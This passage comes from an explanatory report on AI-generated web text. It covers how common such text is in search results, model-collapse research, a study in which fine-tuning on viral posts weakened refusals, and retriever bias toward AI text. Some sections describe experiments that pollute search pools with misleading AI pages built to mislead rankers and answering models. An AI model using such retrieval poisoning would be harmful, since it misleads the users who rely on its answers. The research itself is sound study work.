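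The share varies even more by type of web address. It was 29.5% on .com sites, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Differences in language, length and links explain some of this, but adjusting for them only narrowed the gap between .com and .gov from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. Pew's uncorrected figures for early 2026 have the same order, with about 9% for .com, 5% for .org and 1% each for .edu and .gov.

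The share of AI-written text across the whole web matters less to an agent than the share in its search results. The refund agent will seldom find AI-written text when it looks up a recall on a government site. If it searches for how to tell whether a kettle cracked in transit, it will get results from advice sites, where such text is more common.

He and Govindan tested something close to the second case. Between February and August 2025, they sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions taken from wikiHow titles and examined the top 20 results. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one of the top 10 results led to an AI-dominated site. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. They made up a much smaller share of individual results, roughly 7.5% of 200,000, based on 2,470 identified sites that appeared about six times each. The true figure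 is higher, because most of the sites in the results had too little usable prose to classify. An agent that reads only the first result will therefore usually avoid AI-dominated sites, but one that reads ten results for every question will encounter them often.

Google's results may contain more AI text than that, although this estimate again uses a different unit. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Graphite classified 14% of the articles that rank in Google Search as AI-generated, and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cite. In Graphite's tests, its detector had a false-positive rate of 4.2% and a sensitivity of 99.4%. If those rates hold for these articles, correcting for them lowers the two figures to about 10% and 14%. But Graphite measured the sensitivity on articles it generated with GPT-4o, so that rate is probably too high for text by newer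 models, and the corrected figures may be too low.

The most detailed audit of AI search tools is by Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, through the same web pages that ordinary users see. The answers cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these, and Pangram classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. (ChatGPT's figure is a share of all the sources it cited, including those that the researchers could not read, so it is probably too low.)

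The AI-generated sources came overwhelmingly from obscure sites. The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research which found that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than sites with misinformation do. This may help explain the pattern, since it leaves the tools with less good material.

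The 16% is also likely to be an underestimate. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishers of "AI slop", or low-quality AI text, and it failed to flag 31% of the articles. They could not confirm that AI wrote every article, so the real miss rate may be lower. If the miss rate was 31% and false positives were as rare as Pangram claims, about 23% of the sources would be AI-generated.

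### Is AI-generated text worse?

These counts measure where text came from but not its quality. Allaham and Diakopoulos, for example, did not check whether the sources they flagged contained errors.

Dolezal and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure quality. They surveyed about 850 US adults on six feared effects of AI text, and a majority believed in each one. They then used their monthly samples to test whether each effect was stronger in months with more AI text. They measured this as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

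| Feared change | What the researchers measured | Correlation with the AI share | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Artificially cheerful tone | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | Yes |
| More false statements | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicts | −0.19 | No |
| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
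| More padding | How far the text shrinks when compressed | −0.02 | No |
| A uniform style | Overlap in short letter sequences | 0.24 | No |

Direct comparisons of AI pages with other pages are consistent with the two supported effects. AI pages were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other pages were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. The difference in similarity is small in absolute terms, since AI pages averaged 0.070 and other pages 0.053 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

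It is less clear that AI writing caused either change. The share of AI text rose over the three years, so it would correlate with anything else that rose in that time. The kind of site may also matter, because sales copy tends to be cheerful whoever writes it. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as a paid service or advertising, behind 80% of AI-dominated sites in Common Crawl and 60% of the rest.

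The seemingly reassuring result on false statements comes from a weak test. GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online checked them. Each person covered five pages, so the test included at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight per month. An error rate based on so few pages will vary widely from month to month, which could easily hide a real trend. The measure also counted only claims that evidence contradicted. Checkers would have marked an invented, untraceable customer quote as "not enough evidence", which did not count as an error. Dolezal and colleagues compared AI pages directly with other pages on similarity and tone, but they report no such comparison for accuracy.

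The other negative results are also compatible with modest effects. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to be about 0.34 or more to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The correlation for uniform style is 0.24, which is too low to pass but doesn't show that style is unaffected.

He and Govindan did not check facts either, but they describe how some AI-dominated sites operate. The largest group they traced to one owner had 18 sites, on topics such as recipes and home life, and over 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 sites had no advertising and linked to sites that pay a Russian network to raise their search rankings. An agent that treats agreement between several sites as confirmation could count one publisher many times.

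A site's age is not a reliable sign of quality either. About two-thirds of the AI-dominated sites in Bing's results had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some had switched from human to AI writing, and others had changed purpose. The former site of the Center for Governmental Studies, a non-profit, now hosts generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

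## Does training on AI-generated text make models worse?

AI-generated text on the web can end up in the training data of later models. Model collapse is the loss of quality or diversity when models learn repeatedly from the output of earlier models. It happens reliably in experiments where each model trains only on the previous model's output. The harm is usually limited if developers keep the original text and add AI-generated text to it. AI-generated text that someone has checked or designed for training can improve a model. Losing rare knowledge is a bigger worry, because it can happen without a visible drop in the model's average scores.

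### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier version of that work, which describes two stages. In early model collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late model collapse, it blurs together things that were distinct, and its output no longer resembles the original data.

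Suppose a large collection of text mentions an obscure exception to a consumer law three times. A model learns from this collection and generates a new one of the same size, which becomes the training data for the next model. In the simplest case, the model repeats each statement, on average, as often as it saw it. The actual number of mentions varies by chance, and there is about a 5% chance that the new collection doesn't mention the exception at all. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it. After ten generations, the chance that the exception has disappeared is about 60%. A bigger collection doesn't help if the extra text is about other subjects, because the risk depends on the number of mentions. A fact with 1,000 mentions would be practically safe over the same period.

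A Gaussian, or bell curve, shows the same loss in numbers. Draw *n* samples from a Gaussian with variance *σ²*, and fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then draw *n* samples from the fitted curve, fit another Gaussian to those, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small on average, by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*. This factor applies again in each generation:

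expected variance after *t* generations = *σ²* × ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*t*

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation, so about 37% is left after 100 generations. With 1,000 samples, about 90% is left, and with 10 samples, almost none is left.

Correcting this bias doesn't prevent the collapse. If we divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, each estimate is right on average, so the expected variance never changes. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero eventually, as Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Collapse or Thrive?*. The average stays constant because the variance grows very large in a few runs, while in a typical run it shrinks. With 100 samples and the corrected formula, a typical run keeps just over a third of its variance after 100 generations. With maximum likelihood, a typical run keeps about 13%, well below the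 average of 37%. The mean also drifts, because each generation starts from the previous generation's error.

Language models don't copy frequencies exactly, and their behaviour is less regular. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. The model clearly got worse, but it did not become useless. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on real text first rose, then fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations also produced some text that the original model would never have written.

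In the simple copying process, the number of generations until only one statement remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied the data is. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But the legal exception with three mentions would probably be gone within about ten generations.

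### Replacing real data or adding to it

All of these examples assume that each generation's data replaces everything before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this is unrealistic, because the web keeps its old pages when new ones appear. Training sets also tend to grow. Meta, for example, used 1.4 trillion tokens to train its first Llama model and 15 trillion for the third. The researchers therefore compared what happens when new data replaces the old with what happens when it is added to the old.

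Their mathematical result is for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Each generation adds *n* samples, and the outputs contain random noise with variance *σ²*. The first model learns from real data and has an expected error of *σ²d*/(*n* − *d* − 1). Each later model learns from outputs that earlier models generated, with fresh noise. If the new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of error again, so the error after *t* generations is

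*σ²d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) × *t*

If the new data joins the old, the error is

*σ²d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the batch from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it is added. Its noise has a weight of 1/*i*, which becomes 1/*i*² in the squared error. In a third arrangement, developers discard all the real data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time. The terms are then 1/*i* instead of 1/*i*², and their sum grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

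| Generation | Replace with the same amount of synthetic data | Replace with a growing amount of synthetic data | Keep everything and add synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | About 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | About 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

*Error as a multiple of the first model's error*

Keeping all the data (last column) gives better results than the other approaches. The added synthetic data did little harm, but it didn't improve the model either. By generation 10, the model has ten times as much data as the first, yet its error is 1.55 times as large. If all of that data were real, its error would be a tenth of the first model's or less.

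Experiments with language models mostly agree with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 million to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on the original stories rose with every generation, and by the eighth a model was writing phrases such as "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept the earlier stories and added the new ones, the error stayed level or fell. When they replaced the stories, the error rose faster with a setting that favours likely words, which fits the idea that rare cases disappear first. The "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the effect of repeated training on generated text but not the effect of differences between human and AI text.

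In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, keeping the data greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison in the settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used. They proved that when data accumulates, a Gaussian's expected variance settles at a fixed share of the original, about 98% with 100 samples per generation. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on instruction-following examples. Again, replacing the data led to collapse, but accumulating it did not.

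They then tested a compromise, because a developer can't keep increasing the amount of training. All the data stays available, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size, so the share of real data in the sample shrinks as synthetic data accumulates. Across five kinds of model, including small language models, the error was higher than when models trained on all the data and lower than when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and it usually levelled off. This arrangement is probably the closest to what developers do, except that developers also filter their data. The evidence that it is stable is experimental, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody had proved it mathematically as of 2025.

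### Can a small share of AI text do harm?

Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict the results on accumulation, where the error stays bounded even as the synthetic share grows towards 100%.

A small share of AI-generated data can do lasting harm. Suppose deliveries take 100 hours on average, but a model generates delivery records that average 110 hours. If 1% of a dataset comes from this model, the dataset's average will approach 100.1 hours as the dataset grows. Collecting more data with the same mix reduces the random error but not the extra 0.1 hours, so at some point it is no longer worthwhile.

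The two sides make different assumptions about the synthetic data. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, explain that Dohmatob and colleagues analyse a single round of training in which some of the labels come from a source that differs from reality. In the work on accumulation, the synthetic data comes from models that learned from real data, so it starts out roughly right. The two sides also judge harm differently. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data still helps as much as it should, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit. The error can stay limited even when more data doesn't help, as in the regression example, where nine extra batches brought no improvement.

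Much of the wider dispute also comes from researchers using "model collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, sometimes several in the same paper.

| Definition | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic increase in error | Its error on real data rises quickly and severely |
| Any increase in error | Its error is higher than with real data alone |
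| Diverging error | Its error grows without limit over the generations |
| Collapsing variance | Its output becomes less and less varied |
| Changed scaling law | Extra data no longer improves it at the usual rate |
| Lost or merged groups | Whole types of case vanish or blur together |
| Lost tails | Rare cases vanish |
| Invented data | It produces things that the real data would never contain |

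Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same chart, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment described the rise as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect that error will not rise catastrophically or without limit as long as developers keep adding synthetic data to real data, though they think scaling laws may change. Several of them worked on the accumulation papers, so they are not neutral judges, but even they expect models to lose some rare cases. They say it is unclear how many or how quickly.

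### What recent theory adds

Keeping old data is not the same as getting new data. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study a simplified language model whose training data in each generation contains a share *α* of fresh human text. The rest comes from the previous model. If *α* and the number of samples *n* stay constant, the error settles at

first model's error / (1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (1 − *α*)²)

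For a large *n*, the final error is about 1.3 times the first model's when half the text is fresh, 5.3 times when 10% is, and 50 times when 1% is. But if the dataset keeps growing and the fresh share stays above some minimum, the error falls to zero. This can happen even if the fresh share slowly declines towards zero, as long as the dataset grows fast enough. Keeping old text limits the damage, but Bakshi and Chakraborty also find that accumulating it without fresh text cannot improve the model over the generations.

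They also calculate how filtering with an imperfect AI detector would change a dataset. Suppose half of the dataset is human-written, and the detector has the error rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated for Open Pangram on English text. It wrongly removes 4.5% of the human text and misses 28% of the AI text. Filtering then raises the human share from 50% to 77% and shrinks the dataset to 62% of its original size. If all the AI text comes from a newer model and the detector misses all of it, the detector removes only human text, and the human share falls to 49%.

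Models that train on web data learn from many other models' output as well as their own. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. A source is stable if it never changes, such as a natural source of data or a model that no longer learns. A model is unstable if no path of arrows leads to it from any stable source. A model collapses if its error grows without limit compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Wu and colleagues prove that this happens if and only if the model is unstable or a path leads to it from an unstable model.

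For example, if three models learn only from one another, a fourth model that gets 90% of its data from human writing and 10% from one of the three eventually collapses too. This happens because the three drift further and further from reality, and the fourth keeps learning from their output. By contrast, a model that learns only from AI text does not collapse if that text comes from a model with stable sources. The origin of synthetic data can therefore matter more than its quantity. The proofs cover linear regression and related statistical methods over an endless number of rounds, so they don't predict when a real language model would fail. Such a closed loop is also unlikely among models trained on the general web, since their training data all includes some human text.

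Barzilai and Shamir show that adding generated data to the original data, rather than replacing it, does not always prevent models from getting worse. They prove that, under standard mathematical conditions, a model stays close to the truth even as the real share of its data approaches zero. But they also construct unusual cases that break these conditions. In one, the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of failing, even though the original data is still in the training set. They argue that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

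### AI-generated text made for training

Developers also generate training text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that several recent language models were trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. A common method is to have a model rephrase web pages, so the content still comes from the original page but the form is easier to learn from.

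Niklaus and colleagues tested different ways of doing this. They had a small model rewrite pages from the better part of FineWeb, and mixed the results half and half with original pages. They then trained new models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of each mixture and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The best existing web dataset they tested, DCLM, gave a score of 13.77. Rewriting pages as maths problems with worked solutions gave 15.31, tables 14.83, lists of frequently asked questions 14.45 and tutorials 14.30. (The scores are low because the models are small and saw little text.)

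Of eight earlier rewriting prompts, only one clearly beat DCLM. It turned pages into varied questions and answers and scored 14.58, while summaries scored 13.01 and a prompt for extracting knowledge scored 11.81. Text is therefore not useful simply because AI generated it. A bigger model did not make better text either. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters gave 15.31, and the one with 27 billion gave 14.76. This suggests that the gain comes more from the new format than from knowledge the rewriting model adds. The benchmarks include maths and questions about tables, which probably favours those formats. An average over common benchmarks also can't show whether rewriting loses obscure details.

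Selecting which outputs to train on can add information that the generating model lacks. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of maths problems, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones. Then 79% of the accepted solutions are correct, so the next model learns from much better answers than the first model usually gives. This information comes from the checker, which could be a program that runs code, a proof checker or a person. Barzilai and Shamir cite three studies in which even minimal feedback of this kind greatly reduced the risk of collapse.

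Selection is weak when AI-generated text is hard to check. A checker can easily run a program, but it can't confirm an obscure exception to a consumer law without a reliable source. Selection can also reduce variety if the checker only accepts familiar kinds of answer. Bakshi and Chakraborty write that nobody has thoroughly evaluated how well filtering synthetic data prevents collapse.

Synthetic text is most useful when real examples are scarce. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on different mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the error on real text. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it. Removing the synthetic examples sometimes helped more than doubling the number of real ones did. The researchers did not filter the synthetic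 examples for quality, so a developer who did might benefit more from them.

### The "brain rot" experiment

Human writing can also make a model worse. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trivial social media posts damage language models. The study did not test AI-generated text, though it is often mentioned alongside model collapse. The researchers took a million public posts on Twitter (now X) from 2021 to 2023, a period mostly before ChatGPT's release, and sorted them into junk and control posts in two ways.

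The first way was by engagement. Junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second way was by style and content. GPT-4o-mini classed posts as junk if they had superficial topics or attention-seeking language, such as clickbait. Its labels matched those of human judges 76% of the time.

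The experiment used four small models (0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters) that had already finished their normal training: Llama 3 8B, two Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3 4B. Xing and colleagues trained them further on junk posts, control posts or a mixture (about 1.2 million tokens in the engagement test), then briefly trained them to follow instructions. Across the four models, both kinds of junk led to worse reasoning and worse use of long texts than the control posts did. Junk defined by engagement had the larger effects. The detailed results below are for Llama 3 8B.

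| Test | Original model | Engagement: 0% junk | Engagement: 50% junk | Engagement: 100% junk | Style: 0% junk | Style: 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding and using information in a long text | 93.9 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk score for harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

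As the share of popular, short posts rose from 0% to 100%, the reasoning score fell from 72.1 to 57.2. In most of its wrong answers, the model had answered without reasoning first. When the junk posts were selected by style instead, the score fell less regularly, and mixing in 20% control posts restored it.

The model also became more willing to follow harmful instructions. With junk selected by engagement, the risk score rose from 68.0 to 88.8. But with junk selected by style, training on the control posts alone raised the score from 61.4 to 83.8, and the junk added almost nothing. Many kinds of further training can weaken a model's refusals, so only part of this effect is specific to junk.

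Length explains some of the results, since a model trained only on short posts may learn to give short answers. Xing and colleagues therefore tested the two parts of the engagement measure, popularity and length, separately. Sorting posts by popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points compared with the control posts, and sorting by length alone lowered it by 10.0. For harmful requests, length had the larger effect, 28.6 points compared with 6.4 for popularity. Popularity seems to capture something besides length that harms reasoning, but the study doesn't establish what.

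The damage was only partly reversible. When the model revised its answers using its own criticism, it made more errors. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped reasoning at roughly the original rate, but the stronger model's help may explain some of the better answers. Xing and colleagues also gave the damaged model ten times as many instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The gap to the original model narrowed from 20.0 to 17.3 points on reasoning, from 22.9 to 9 on long texts and from 27.4 to 17.4 on harmful requests.

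The experiment is good evidence that a developer should not finish a small model's training on viral posts. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of junk scattered through trillions of tokens of other text, because these models trained on the junk last, with no other text mixed in. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and Xing and colleagues call the work a pilot study.

### Are the leading models getting worse?

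If AI-generated text were causing a general decline in models, the decline should show up in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Developers measure how well a model predicts text with the loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure and argued that developers should use it to compare progress.

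The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

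This is strong evidence against a general decline at the leading companies. The models got better at predicting unseen text during these years, even as AI text became much more common on the web. Loss is also a more direct test than a benchmark score because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. A decline in pretraining would therefore show up in the loss, whatever the improvements at that later stage.

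But the record doesn't show that AI text is harmless, because developers changed many things at once, including the amount of computing power. The loss might have fallen even faster with cleaner data. gw (2026), a commentator on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration reflects OpenAI catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining. If so, the acceleration isn't evidence about data quality either way, although the long-term fall in loss still is.

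The record is also weak evidence about rare knowledge, because loss is an average over all the text in the test. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on an obscure fact, and a new model gives those tokens only about a third of the probability that the old model did. The average loss would rise by about 0.001, which is tiny next to a fall of 0.156 a year. The measure is also limited by the test text, since a company's code contains few exceptions to consumer law and a model could forget all of them without affecting the result. To detect such forgetting, developers would have to ask successive models the same questions about facts that only a few documents mention.

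## What happens when agents retrieve AI-generated pages?

AI-generated pages can affect an agent even if no model was trained on them, because the text of a page returned by a search goes straight into the agent's context. Experiments show that this can make an agent's sources less varied and less independent of one another. There is much weaker evidence that it makes answers less accurate on average.

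### From published page to answer

Suppose the refund agent has to check whether a glass kettle can crack from limescale rather than rough handling in transit. Before a web page can influence its answer, a crawler has to download it. Software then extracts the text, usually splits it into passages, and stores the result in an index.

When the agent sends a query, the search system ranks the passages. Keyword ranking scores a passage by how often it contains the words in the query, with more weight for rare words. The usual formula is BM25. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that keyword methods remain common for large collections because they are efficient. Dense retrieval compares meanings instead. A small language model turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, and the system scores the passage by multiplying the two lists number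 by number and adding up the results (the inner product). A passage about "mineral deposits" can therefore score well on a query about limescale. Many systems then use a slower model, called a re-ranker, to reorder the best results.

The agent or its search tool next selects which results to read, and it doesn't have to follow the ranking. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search*, 53% of the websites cited by AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google Search, did not appear in Google's own top results. Finally, the model reads the selected text and writes an answer or takes an action. It may cite some of the pages, but an agent that only takes an action, such as paying a refund, may cite none. Citations don't reliably show which pages influenced the model, because it can cite a page that made no difference or rely on one it doesn't cite.

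### Do search systems favour AI-written text?

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, gave the first evidence that neural search methods favor AI-generated text. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages without changing their meaning. People who compared 50 pairs from each collection, without knowing which version was AI-written, almost always judged the two equally relevant to the query. The researchers then mixed the originals with the rewrites and checked which version each search method ranked higher.

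For the abstracts, a dense retriever called ANCE ranked a relevant AI rewrite first for 24.7% of queries and a relevant original first for 15.3%. BM25 ranked originals first more often, for 26.7% of queries compared with 21.0% for rewrites. But when a re-ranker called monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results, rewrites came first for 39.7% of queries and originals for 19.7%. Dai and colleagues named the tendency to rank AI-generated text higher "source bias".

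In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) dispute that the bias is inherent in dense retrieval. They point out that all the dense retrievers in the original study had been trained on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. They tested one of these retrievers, Contriever, before and after that training. On the abstracts, it favoured originals before training (27.7% against 22.7%) and rewrites afterwards (31.0% against 24.0%). When they trained Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages instead, it put originals first far more often (41.7% against 14.6%), and when they trained it on AI rewrites of those passages, it favoured rewrites (36.7% against 22.1%).

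Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found a similar pattern with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages marked as relevant leaned towards AI text on every dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin. General-purpose retrievers varied. GTE leaned towards AI text on 13 datasets, while BCE leaned towards human text on 12. The researchers also took three retrievers that had not trained on relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. This moved them towards AI text in 34 of 42 retriever-dataset combinations and weakened an existing preference for AI text in the other eight.

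Huang and colleagues suggest that retrievers learn a shortcut, scoring passages partly on features that tend to accompany relevance. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest and to use slightly more specific words. AI text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that has learned to favor these features will also favor AI text. Fluency alone explains little, however. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had attributed the bias to the low perplexity (high predictability) of AI text. But Xion and Nejdl found that retrievers gave the more predictable passage in a pair the higher score only about half the time, as expected by chance. In the data of Huang and colleagues, the correlation between perplexity and score was no stronger than −0.033.

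These tests hold the facts constant to isolate the effect of wording, so they are a limited guide to the web. Real AI pages often contain different information from the human pages they compete with, and web search engines also use other signals, such as links. In He and Govindan's study, Bing ranked AI-dominated sites slightly lower than others. A company that builds its own document search around a dense retriever may be more exposed to the bias, because such a system usually lacks those other signals. The company would need to test its own retriever, since even among widely used ones, some favor AI-written text and others favor human-written text.

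### How models choose among results

AI text may gain a further advantage when a language model picks from the results. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same product. Each model chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

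Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI search tools describe brands, then tested whether models had an extra preference for their own writing. Across products, film summaries and paper abstracts, this preference averaged 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The test would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing between sales descriptions is different from looking up facts. Żatuchin cites other research in which models showed no preference for their own text when answering factual questions from retrieved passages.

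Dates and author labels can also change which text a model favours. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tested seven models as re-rankers and added invented publication dates to passages without changing the text. All seven moved passages with newer dates up, which made the top half of the results 0.3 to 1.3 years newer on average. This would help any site that constantly publishes new pages, which AI makes easier. Author labels may work against AI text, as *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models can favour sources labelled as human-written, but few web pages carry such a label.

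Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, studied a live product, Google's AI Overviews, on "Your Money or Your Life" queries, which cover topics such as health and finance. The summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for search rank. Most of the difference came from cited documents that were not in the retrieved results. The study is observational, so it can't establish that AI authorship caused the extra citations. AI pages may answer common questions more directly.

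### Adding AI pages to search results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how a growing share of AI pages affects search results and final answers. The researchers, from the search company Naver, took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO and collected ten Google results for each. They then added AI pages one at a time until each question had 20 AI pages, or 67% of its pool. A small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the pages and answered the questions from the top ten results, and a larger one, GPT-5-mini, checked the answers.

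In one scenario, the AI pages imitated content farms, which mass-produce articles to attract search traffic. GPT-5-nano combined a random selection of the original pages into a new article and added distinctive keywords from them. In the other, it wrote clickbait without using the originals, then replaced correct names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. The researchers ran each scenario with two rankers, BM25 and GPT-5-nano.

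| Pages added | Ranker | AI share of pool | AI share of top ten | AI share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| None | GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Search-optimised | BM25 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| Search-optimised | BM25 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| Search-optimised | GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 50% | 24% | 0.1% | 66.8% |
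| Misleading | BM25 | 67% | 19% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| Misleading | GPT-5-nano | 67% | 0.1% | 0% | 67.9% |

BM25 favoured the search-optimised pages. With 20 AI pages and ten originals to rank, it put 8.1 AI pages in the top ten on average, compared with 6.7 expected by chance. Each AI page was therefore about twice as likely as an original to reach the top ten. The added keywords probably explain why BM25 favoured AI pages here but not in the experiment by Dai and colleagues.

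Accuracy stayed at about 68% to 70% throughout. Yu and colleagues call this "deceptively healthy", because the answers look as good as before while most of the human-written sources have disappeared from the results. But GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of the optimised pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, perhaps because each optimised page drew on several pages. The experiment therefore shows what happens when good AI summaries displace weaker pages, but not whether accuracy would hold if the AI pages contained more errors than the pages they displaced.

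The misleading pages had much less success. GPT-5-nano kept almost all of them out of the top ten. BM25 let more through, and they made up 19% to 24% of the top ten in the later rounds, but the answering model hardly ever cited them. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

The fall in accuracy with BM25 may be due to chance. With GPT-5-nano as the ranker, almost no misleading pages reached the top ten, so the model answered from nearly the same pages in every round, but its accuracy still varied between 66.6% and 69.0%. That range is about as large as the fall with BM25. The misleading pages were also a mild test, since 38.4% of them were still correct and nobody had tuned them to fool a particular ranker, which an attacker who plants posts might do.

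### When a model retrieves its own answers

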